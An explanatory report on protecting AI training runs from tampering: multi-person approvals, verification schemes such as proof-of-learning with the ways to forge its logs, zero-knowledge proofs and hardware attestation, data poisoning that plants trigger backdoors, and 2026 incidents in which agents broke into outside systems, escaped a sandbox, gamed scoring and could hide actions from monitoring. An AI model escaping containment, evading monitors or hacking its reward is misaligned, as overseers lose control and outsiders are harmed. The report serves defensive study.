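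While a model is still in training, its fingerprint changes even without an attack. If its weights are 12, 7 and 30, the fingerprint is 116. An honest training step would change the weights to 11, 8 and 30, which gives 117. If an intruder interferes with the step and the weights become 11, 8 and 33, the fingerprint is 126. The developer sees it go from 116 to 126, but nobody can know that it should have been 117 without doing the step again. As Banerjee and Aarne put it, there is no stable reference to compare with.

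Hashes are still useful during training whenever the weights are not supposed to change. If the software computes a hash when it saves a checkpoint and checks it when the run restarts, it will detect any change made to the file in between, unless an intruder has also replaced the stored hash. To guard against that, the developer can digitally sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can make a new one. The signed record can also state which data and settings produced the checkpoint and how it did in tests.

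A signature shows that the holder of the key approved these exact weights. If someone tampered with the training code before the checkpoint was complete, the developer will sign the tampered weights in good faith.

Keeping a copy of the weights after every step would at least let investigators find when something went wrong. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the large Olmo 3 model takes 64 gigabytes, so copies from 600,000 steps would take more than 38 million gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also keep the gradients and data for each step, but concede that storage would be a major obstacle. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps takes a thousandth of the space, but leaves 999 steps between copies unrecorded.

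### Approvals, separate duties and logs

Many of these protections fail if one person can switch them off. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend requiring approval from more than one person to change datasets or filters, or to release a model.

Requiring two people for every change to the training data gives much stronger protection when few people have access, as some invented numbers show. Suppose attackers have a one in 1,000 chance each year of bribing, blackmailing or hacking any particular employee who can change the data. If 1,000 employees can do so, the chance that the attackers succeed with at least one of them is 63 per cent. If every change needs two people, the attackers must succeed with at least two, and the chance drops to 26 per cent, which is still uncomfortably high. If only 50 employees have access, the chance is about 5 per cent when one is enough and about 0.1 per cent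 when two are needed.

The calculation assumes that each success is independent of the others, so it fails if an executive gives orders to both approvers. Approval also gives no protection if the second person clicks "yes" without reading the change, which is a real danger when colleagues or coding agents submit hundreds of changes a day.

Separation of duties means giving the parts of a sensitive job to different people. The engineer who writes a change to the training code should not also approve it, and whoever runs the training should not be able to erase the logs. Logs do not stop an attack, but they let investigators work out afterwards who changed what, if the attacker couldn't edit them and somebody reads them.

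Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and they want research into less disruptive versions. An engineer who has to wait a day for approval to fix a typo in a script will look for a way around the rule, and may well find one that an attacker can also use.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had disrupted work on more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that the interference had not affected its commercial services or its main language models. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

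Neither side's figure is reliable. ByteDance had an interest in making the incident look small, and the people who posted about it were anonymous and angry. The sum ByteDance claimed from the former intern in court isn't a measure of its losses either. Outsiders can be fairly sure only that the sabotage happened and that ByteDance took it seriously enough to sue.

Chinese news reports said the intern was unhappy about how his team allocated computing power and had tampered with code his colleagues relied on. If so, he needed no foreign sponsor or zero-day exploit. Sabotage of this kind would have looked like an ordinary bug to his colleagues. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code might have stopped him.

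### Compromised suppliers

The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Mercor reached AI companies through software and data they had bought or downloaded. Two incidents from 2025 came closer to the training process.

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported finding two models whose files ran hidden commands on the computer of anyone who loaded them. The models were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Some older file formats for weights can contain program code as well as numbers, and the site's scanner had missed the code in these files. ReversingLabs thought the files were probably a trial of the technique rather than a real attack. A developer who starts from someone else's checkpoint can avoid hidden code by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers, although the numbers may still hold a backdoor.

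In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had kept documents about its work for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. This was a lapse, not a known attack. But suppliers pay people to write and rate answers according to written instructions, and someone who changes those instructions can change what a model learns without altering the data directly.

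None of these cases is known to have altered a commercial model, but they show that attackers and accidents can reach the places where someone could alter one.

### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which adds guidance on generative AI to its general advice on secure software. It recommends that developers protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes, and check data for signs of poisoning before using them. For weights, it suggests measures such as hashes, digital signatures and approval by several people. It also recommends tracking the origin of data "when known", a sensible qualifier, though it exempts much of the text on the web. Following the guidance is voluntary. NIST wrote it under President Biden's executive order on AI and did not withdraw it when President Trump revoked the order.

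In May 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued *AI Data Security*, which includes specific advice on data from the web. Public collections of training data often consist of a list of addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. A domain may expire after the list is made, and an attacker may buy it before a developer downloads the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of two large image collections. The agencies advise whoever makes the list to add a hash of each item, so that later users can see whether it has changed. This works for a fixed list but not for a crawler that visits a page for the first time, because no earlier hash exists.

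The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI, in December 2025. Developers who follow it must record the address of public training data and when they collected it, so they can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. They must keep separate, restricted environments for developing and tuning models, and publish hashes of the model components they share. ETSI assumes that developers will usually discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. The standard is not a law, but a customer can require it in a contract.

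### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on training data ("data poisoning") and on ready-made components used in training ("model poisoning"). But it applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed those duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that this law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, were already in force and remain so.

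| Duties apply from | To whom | What they require that bears on training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation of the training data and their origin; a public summary of the training content |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate |
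| 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | The same |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so pretraining the large Olmo 3 model took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion operations, or roughly 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold. The cybersecurity duty therefore covers the largest commercial models but leaves out many models that companies and public bodies download and adapt.

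"Adequate" is a vague standard. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign it agree to protect against insider threats, including models that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Its listed measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. The public summary of training content is less useful for security. Under the Commission's template, large companies name the top 10 per cent of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content, and a small site with 250 poisoned pages could easily fall outside that group.

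Article 15 has a gap too. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which covers a hacker or a hostile website but not a chief executive who secretly orders a change to the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is broader, requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". But an executive could still argue that he had authorised the change himself.

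The postponed duties will also be awkward to carry out. In 2027, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model will have to take appropriate measures against poisoning, but it didn't train the model and probably can't inspect the weights, so it will depend on what the model's developer tells it.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The guidance and laws mostly concern keeping attackers out of a training run, but in 2026 developers also had to contain their own models. Modern reinforcement learning and testing give agents computers on which to run commands, and some agents used them to get into other people's systems.

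In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

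These incidents are hard to place in a list of attackers, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face and the agents were not trying to change their own training. But protecting outsiders and protecting the training run overlap. In reinforcement learning, an agent that can access the scoring program may earn high scores without doing the task, and training then makes that behaviour more likely. Hugging Face also supplies models and datasets to much of the industry, so an intruder there could affect other companies' training.

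Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of the time could carry out an attack on integrity. The break-ins show that models now have part of that ability, though the published accounts describe unauthorised access to outside systems, not an agent altering its successor. A careful developer would now treat an agent with access to the training code much like a new employee and give it only the permissions its task needs.

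### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work. News reports used the word "pause" for several different things.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | Stated reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning for its newest models, and its largest planned run | Safety, after the July attack | Over; the large run started on 28 August |
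| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Improving security and alignment | Stricter rules for tests |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training since 1 October, without internet access |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | More time to protect the weights and improve alignment | Delayed until January at least |

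OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described it as a pause in frontier training after an unreleased model had left its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. ABC News' headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), is more accurate because only some training stopped. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause interrupted reinforcement learning for two weeks.

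The second pause was wider. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the incident that caused it to 20 September. While training was suspended, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used in web software, and Brotli's developers then released corrected versions. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

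The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is a problem for integrity as well as containment, since logs are of little use for investigating a training run if an agent inside it can avoid them. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

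Anthropic's delay was different because, by its own account, no incident had prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It could also give the company time to look for hidden behaviour in a model before that model helps to build the next one, though two weeks is a short time to search for something many auditors have failed to find.

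According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. Isolation makes it harder for a thief to get in and for an agent to get out. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how the company counts vulnerabilities and how many remain. Replacing outside software reduces reliance on suppliers, but it gives up code that many outsiders have examined.

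Neither company had stopped developing AI, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on interviews by Axios, lists two GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI released on 17 November after postponing an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety criteria. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for slower development but considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

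Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic's delay amounts to. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quoted the announcement, suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for the later stages anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter techtrenches.dev, similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. It still concludes that the company did move something, saying that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

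## Verification: showing that a model was trained as claimed

Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for when it started a training run, what data it used and whether anyone interfered. Verification of training is meant to give them evidence. The trainer declares the data and procedure and keeps a record of the run. An auditor examines the record and decides whether the declared data and procedure produced the finished weights.

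The obvious way to check a training claim is to repeat the whole run. This costs as much as the original training, about $2.75 million for Olmo 3, and the auditor needs all the data, which many companies would refuse to share. Even if the claim is true, the repeat usually ends with slightly different weights because of rounding. Researchers have mostly tried to avoid one of these problems at a time.

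### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning* mainly for disputes over ownership. A thief who copies a finished model has its final weights but not its training history, so the real trainer can prove ownership by producing that history. During training, she saves a checkpoint every k steps and logs which examples went into each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. She encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a date so that no one can copy it later and claim to have been first.

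The verifier first runs a statistical test on the initial checkpoint to see whether its weights look random, as they should if the model was trained from scratch. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were an extremely lucky random start. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one model failed the test after an average of seven training steps and another after one, when both were barely better than guessing. A trainer who starts from somebody else's model has to supply a log for that model too. This would be a serious obstacle today, since many companies fine-tune models whose developers don't publish one.

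Next, the verifier picks some stretches of the run. For each one, he loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the k steps with the logged data and settings, and compares his result with the next checkpoint in the log. He accepts the stretch if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

W(t+k) stands for the logged weights and W′(t+k) for the verifier's. d is a measure of distance, and δ is the difference the verifier will tolerate.

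The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes and much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. Jia and colleagues measured both on two small image classifiers. On a scale where the distance between separately trained models is 1, repeating a single training step of the smaller classifier gave an error of about 0.001, and repeating all 78,000 steps from the same start, with the same data in the same order, gave an error of about 0.96. Because a full rerun ends up nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, the verifier checks short stretches of training.

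The computation needed to rerun even short stretches of training adds up, so the verifier checks only the few largest weight changes in each pass through the training data. Honest training usually changes the weights a little at a time, and Jia and colleagues expected a forger to need a large change somewhere. They also argued that working backwards from the final weights would take a forger at least as much computation as honest training.

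### Two ways to fake the log

Zhang and colleagues disputed this within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, then tried to repeat the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that Zhang's practical attack worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were, which the verifier decides. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and didn't depend on controlling the checkpoint spacing.

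One way to forge a training log for a stolen model requires no training. Suppose a weight is 0 in a random starting model and 1 in the stolen one. The forger writes a log of 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, in which the weight is 0.001, 0.002 and so on, and claims to have used a learning rate of practically zero. The verifier loads the checkpoint at 0.500 and repeats the training up to the next checkpoint. With that learning rate the weight stays at 0.500, while the log has 0.501. The difference of 0.001 is within a tolerance of 0.008, so the forger passes. The forger can even list random noise as the training data, because the data have practically no effect at that learning rate.

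The other attack exploits the rule about large changes. If the forger knows that the verifier checks the five largest changes in each pass, he does five genuine training steps with a high learning rate and fills the rest with evenly spaced checkpoints. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier picked the five genuine steps every time.

A stricter rule catches the log with the tiny steps. The verifier can reject a step unless the error is smaller than both the change recorded in the log and the change he got himself. In the example his own change is zero, so he rejects the step. Fang and colleagues report that this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. The attack with five genuine steps depends on the forger knowing which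 steps the verifier will check, so the verifier should choose them at random after he receives the log.

A trainer who lies about the training data is harder to catch than someone who stole the model, because most of the trainer's log is genuine. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses forgeability, in which someone replaces examples in the log with different ones that change the weights in almost the same way. A log that passes verification within a tolerance therefore shows only that the declared data could have produced the weights, not that they did. Requiring the trainer to publish a hash of each batch before using it makes forgery harder, because the trainer then has to find the substitutes in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery and use on large models as unsolved.

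### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in October 2025. They wanted to catch a dishonest trainer at the step where he interferes, instead of examining a log when the run ends. They call the trainer Bob and the auditor Alice.

1. Alice and Bob start from the same checkpoint.
2. Bob trains the whole model for one step. He gives Alice the new weights, the batch of data he says he used, and the settings.
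3. Alice loads the old checkpoint and freezes the early layers, so that training can't change them.
4. She repeats the step on the declared batch, updating only the last layer or the last few.
5. She measures the distance between her version of those layers and Bob's, and rejects his step if the distance is too large.

The test is

‖W(A) − W(B)‖₂ < ε

W(A) stands for the layers Alice retrained and W(B) for the same layers in Bob's model. To get the distance, she squares the difference between each pair of weights, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For example, if there were only two weights, and Alice had 0.500 and 0.300 and Bob had 0.503 and 0.296, the distance would be √(0.003² + 0.004²), or 0.005. To choose the threshold ε, Alice repeats honest steps several times with different random numbers and picks a value that most of the resulting distances fall below.

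In a training step, the software first runs the text forward through all the layers to get a prediction, then works backwards from the last layer to the first to find the gradient. Fang and colleagues count the backward pass as about twice as much work as the forward pass, so a full step takes about three times as much work as the forward pass alone. Alice needs the whole forward pass but only the very start of the backward pass, so her check takes little more than a third of the work of a full step. Seddik and colleagues' measurements fit this, with checks up to three times faster than training.

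They tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuning each on a single H100 chip. Bob secretly replaced part of a batch with examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. Each batch held at least 128 examples, so poisoning 10 per cent of it meant replacing about 13 examples. The table shows how often the model refused when the trigger was present, with standard deviations.

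| Model | Clean batch | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | Poison at which the last layer alone clearly differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.2% | 56.4% ± 30.7 | 88.1% ± 10.1 | 50% |
| Falcon 3 1B | 2.5% | 42.7% ± 20.2 | 69.8% ± 9.8 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 15.7% ± 9.8 | 69.3% ± 14.9 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.5% | 24.5% ± 11.1 | 84.1% ± 13.7 | 10% |

The Llama figure of 56.4 per cent is very uncertain, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 26 to 87 per cent. More poison also made the attack less stealthy. With 25 per cent of the batch poisoned, Llama also refused 32 per cent of ordinary requests, which any developer would notice. Teaching the models to answer harmful requests was harder. With 10 per cent of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 18.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 5.8 per cent after clean training, though the uncertainty ranges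 overlap.

Llama was the easiest model to poison at 10 per cent. It was also the only one where checking the last layer alone, which takes the least computation, missed the poison. Retraining a few more layers revealed low levels of poison in Llama too, with some extra computation. Bob was easier to catch if he secretly ran additional poisoned steps before reporting, since three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

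These results are ratios that compare Alice's distance from a dishonest Bob with her distance from an honest one. They show that the two distances differ, but not how often Alice would catch a cheat or accuse an honest trainer.

Seddik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Alice needs the same hardware as Bob. The check doesn't suit LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter and leaves the last layer unchanged. It also works less well if Alice checks several steps at once, because her frozen layers fall behind Bob's. The researchers have not yet tried the check on larger models, pretraining or reinforcement learning.

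Another gap, which their experiments didn't cover, is that Alice never compares the early layers. Bob could train those on the poisoned batch, calculate the last layer honestly from the declared batch, and give her the combined model. Her last layer would match his, and the altered early layers would become part of the agreed starting point for the next step. It is unclear how well a backdoor confined to the early layers would work, but they contain most of the weights. Alice could randomly choose which layers to check after Bob has handed over the model. But to reach an early layer she has to work backwards through all the later ones, which would take much of the computation she was trying to avoid.

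### When the poison is in the declared data

If Bob truthfully declares a batch that contains the blue-teapot conversations, Alice will get the same weights and accept the step. A more exact check wouldn't help, because all these methods compare what the trainer did with what he declared. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, and a trainer could collect that many from a public website and declare them all in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers study a company's data filters, then fill public code repositories with material that gets past them. The company trains a coding agent on this material, and the agent starts adding security flaws to American software. An auditor who repeated every step of that training run would find nothing wrong. The flattering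 version of GPT-4o would also have passed, since OpenAI says it carried out the training it intended.

Verification is still useful here because it makes the record of the data reliable. Without it, a developer could give investigators a cleaned-up list. It also makes poisoning harder for a dishonest employee, who must either declare the poisoned data, which filters and colleagues may then find, or leave it off the list and risk failing the check.

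### How many steps to check

Alice doesn't have to check every step. If she checks 5 per cent of them at random, and a check catches a bad step 90 per cent of the time, each bad step has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of exposing Bob. The chance that he gets away with n bad steps is 0.955ⁿ, so she catches him at least once with probability

1 − 0.955ⁿ

With 20 bad steps this is about 60 per cent, and with 50 it is about 90 per cent.

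| Share of steps checked | 1 bad step | 20 bad steps | 50 bad steps | 250 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 17% | 36% | 90% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 18% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each check takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so checking 5 per cent of the steps would add less than 2 per cent to the total. This estimate relies on some optimistic assumptions.

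Bob must not know which steps Alice will check. She can't choose them after the run, because she needs the checkpoint from just before each one, and keeping every checkpoint takes too much storage. She would have to ask for the checkpoints during training, without warning and after Bob has committed to that step's weights. If she instead repeats whole blocks of 1,000 steps between saved checkpoints, Bob can put all 20 bad steps in one block, which reduces her chance of catching him to at most 5 per cent.

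The formula also treats the checks as independent. If Bob has found a kind of poison that the check can't detect, the check will miss all 50 bad steps.

The 90 per cent figure is invented, and it is probably far too high for a subtle attack. Suppose Bob slips 250 undeclared documents into a run like Olmo 3's pretraining, scattered so that nearly all land in different steps. Each step's batch has about eight million tokens, so a document of 1,680 tokens makes up about 0.02 per cent of it. The lowest concentration Seddik and colleagues tested was nearly 500 times as high. If Alice's check detected such a step only 1 per cent of the time, her chance of catching Bob at all would drop from near certainty to about 12 per cent.

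False alarms are also a problem. If Alice sets ε so that 99 per cent of honest steps pass, the other 1 per cent fail. Pretraining Olmo 3 took more than 600,000 steps, so checking 5 per cent of them would produce at least 300 false alarms.

Deterministic training would solve both problems. If an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights, Alice needs no tolerance, and a single undeclared document in a batch of millions of tokens would almost certainly show up. The forger's log of tiny steps would also fail. But when Jia and colleagues tried PyTorch's deterministic settings in 2021, the error over a whole run fell by less than half for one classifier and not at all for the other. Donaghy and colleagues' more recent OPEN-1B lets people with different chips repeat a training step exactly.

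### Zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat a training step exactly, Alice still has to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

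For a model, the secrets are the weights and the training data. The trainer commits to both, using something like a hash, so that she can't change them later. She then produces a proof that running the declared training procedure on that data gives those weights. The auditor never sees the data and doesn't have to trust the trainer, only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

The drawback is that such proofs take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer, because training runs for a long time, involves random choices and makes each step depend on the one before. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports an early test in which a computation on a small image model took 1.5 seconds and proving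 it took 16.7. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, only slightly less than repeating the computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several later systems. The largest model in the comparison is an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, from a system called Kaizen. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step, although checking the proof takes only 0.13 seconds. At that speed, proving 600,000 steps one after another would take nearly 17 years, for a model about 3,000 times smaller than Olmo 3. Proving steps in parallel, which *zkDL* (2023) was designed to do, would shorten the wait, but all the computation would still cost money.

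Liang and colleagues' comparison omits at least one relevant system. *VRMaaS* (2026), a proposal for making the scores used in reinforcement learning checkable, cites VeriLoRA, which applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning language models with adapters. The 10.1 million weights are therefore not the limit for every kind of training.

Liang and colleagues' own system handles much larger models because it doesn't prove how the model was trained. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test passages, and the trainer proves what loss the model gets on them. A trainer who saw the passages before committing could train the model to do well on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof for a 512-token passage would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They got this figure by timing the main operations separately on artificial numbers and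 adding up the times, not by running a complete proof on a real model.

This kind of proof could prevent a company from exaggerating a model's abilities while still letting it keep the weights secret. But it would miss the blue-teapot backdoor, as a benchmark would, unless the test passages happened to contain the trigger. Although their title includes "Proof of Training", Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

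ZKAudit, another verification system, does more to address poison in the declared data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trainer proves that the committed data produced the model, and auditors can later request other calculations, with a proof of each result. For example, an auditor could ask how many training documents contain the words "blue teapot" and get a reliable count without reading any of them. But the auditor has to know what to ask, and the method is slow. Proving one training step for a model with 3.5 million weights took 328 seconds.

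### Protected hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs a statement that includes the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. This is called attestation. For training, the statement could be that a genuine chip ran this exact code on data with this hash and produced weights with that hash.

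Hardware attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip trains the model at close to its normal speed and only adds encryption and a signature. In principle the method could therefore work for very large models, though published demonstrations mostly involve small models or running models that are already trained. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and everyone who has handled the signing keys. A chip that makes an undetected calculation error will also sign the wrong result.

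Attestation is a particular problem when the person under suspicion owns the machine, because they may have physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they read a server's memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracted keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a statement about a training run that never happened. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training from its gradients, cites both Laminator, which uses attestation to back up claims about a model, and CipherSteal, an attack that steals input data from neural networks in protected hardware. Attestation is more convincing if the machines are in a data centre that the trainer can't enter.

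### Repeating the run and settling disputes

The last approach accepts the trainer's result unless somebody objects. A challenger repeats the run, and if her final weights differ from the trainer's, a referee has to find out who is wrong. In a run of 600,000 steps, he first asks both for a hash of their weights at step 300,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, so he asks about step 450,000, and otherwise he asks about step 150,000. Each answer halves the range, so after about 20 questions he has found the first step on which they disagree, and he repeats only that step to see whose result is right.

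This works only if honest runs match exactly, because otherwise two honest people would disagree from the first step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh built such a system in 2024 and made training match on three types of Nvidia chip, for models with up to 117 million weights. The deterministic methods of 2026 would allow larger models, such as OPEN-1B (1.6 billion weights), although Donaghy and colleagues did not test a dispute between hostile parties.

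One honest challenger is enough, however many dishonest ones there are, but that challenger has to repeat the entire training run and see all the data. Few people could afford this for a leading commercial model, and no company would give its training data to a stranger. The trainer has little reason to be honest if nobody ever challenges a result.

| Method | What it shows | Whom or what the auditor must still trust | Largest model shown |
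|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | The last layers match the declared batch, within a tolerance | Whoever sets the threshold; identical hardware | 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data and procedure gave these weights | The mathematics and the checking software | 10.1 million weights in Liang and colleagues' comparison, which omits VeriLoRA |
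| Zero-knowledge proof of a result | The committed model gets a certain loss on chosen text | The same, and whoever chooses the text | 13 billion weights, estimated from separate parts |
| Attestation by hardware | A genuine chip ran this code on this data | The chip's maker, its keys and whoever can touch the machine | No clear record for a complete large run |
| Exact repetition with a referee | Any false step, if somebody repeats the run | At least one honest challenger, and the referee | 117 million weights with a way to settle disputes; 1.6 billion for exact repetition of a full run's steps |

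An auditor could combine several of these methods, for example by using hardware attestation for the whole run and exactly repeating a random sample of training steps. To avoid detection, a dishonest developer would then have to defeat the hardware and also be lucky enough that the sample missed the falsified steps. Reinforcement learning would take more work to verify because the model generates its own training data during training. The auditor would have to check the model's answers and their scores as well as the changes to the weights.

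Customers also need to know that the model they use is the one the auditor checked. Anyone who downloads the weights can compare hashes, but a company that only sells access could have one model verified and serve another, perhaps because the other is cheaper to run. Liang and colleagues mention two systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, that can prove a particular answer came from a committed model.

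## Public trust: what people say, and whether secure training earns it

Researchers who work on secure training tend to suggest that it will help the public trust AI, though few people will ever read an audit of a training run and even fewer could judge its quality. Whether the researchers are right depends partly on what people distrust now, and pollsters have asked about this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

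### Trust in answers, companies and regulators

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting firm KPMG paid for part of the study. They defined trust as being willing to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system by relying on its output or giving it personal information. Asked about AI either in general or in one of three uses, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust it, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither.

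National figures ranged from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland. More people had faith in AI's technical ability (65 per cent) than in its safety, security and ethics (52 per cent). The second figure combines security with fairness and privacy, so it doesn't show how many people doubted AI's security.

Edelman, a public-relations firm, found an even wider gap in a poll of five countries in late 2025. In China 87 per cent of people trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Chinese developers have no known method of securing training that American ones lack, so something else must explain most of the difference. People probably judge AI partly by what they think of the companies and officials behind it. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise something their government promotes.

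American pollsters have asked separately about trust in AI's answers, in the companies and in the government. AI Directory (2026) reports that 21 per cent of people in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how confident they were in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly", and in the government to regulate it "effectively". Gallup (2025) asked 3,007 adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies after the summer's incidents (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

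| What people were judging | Source | High trust | Some | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from AI | AI Directory, on the poll of March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 27% |
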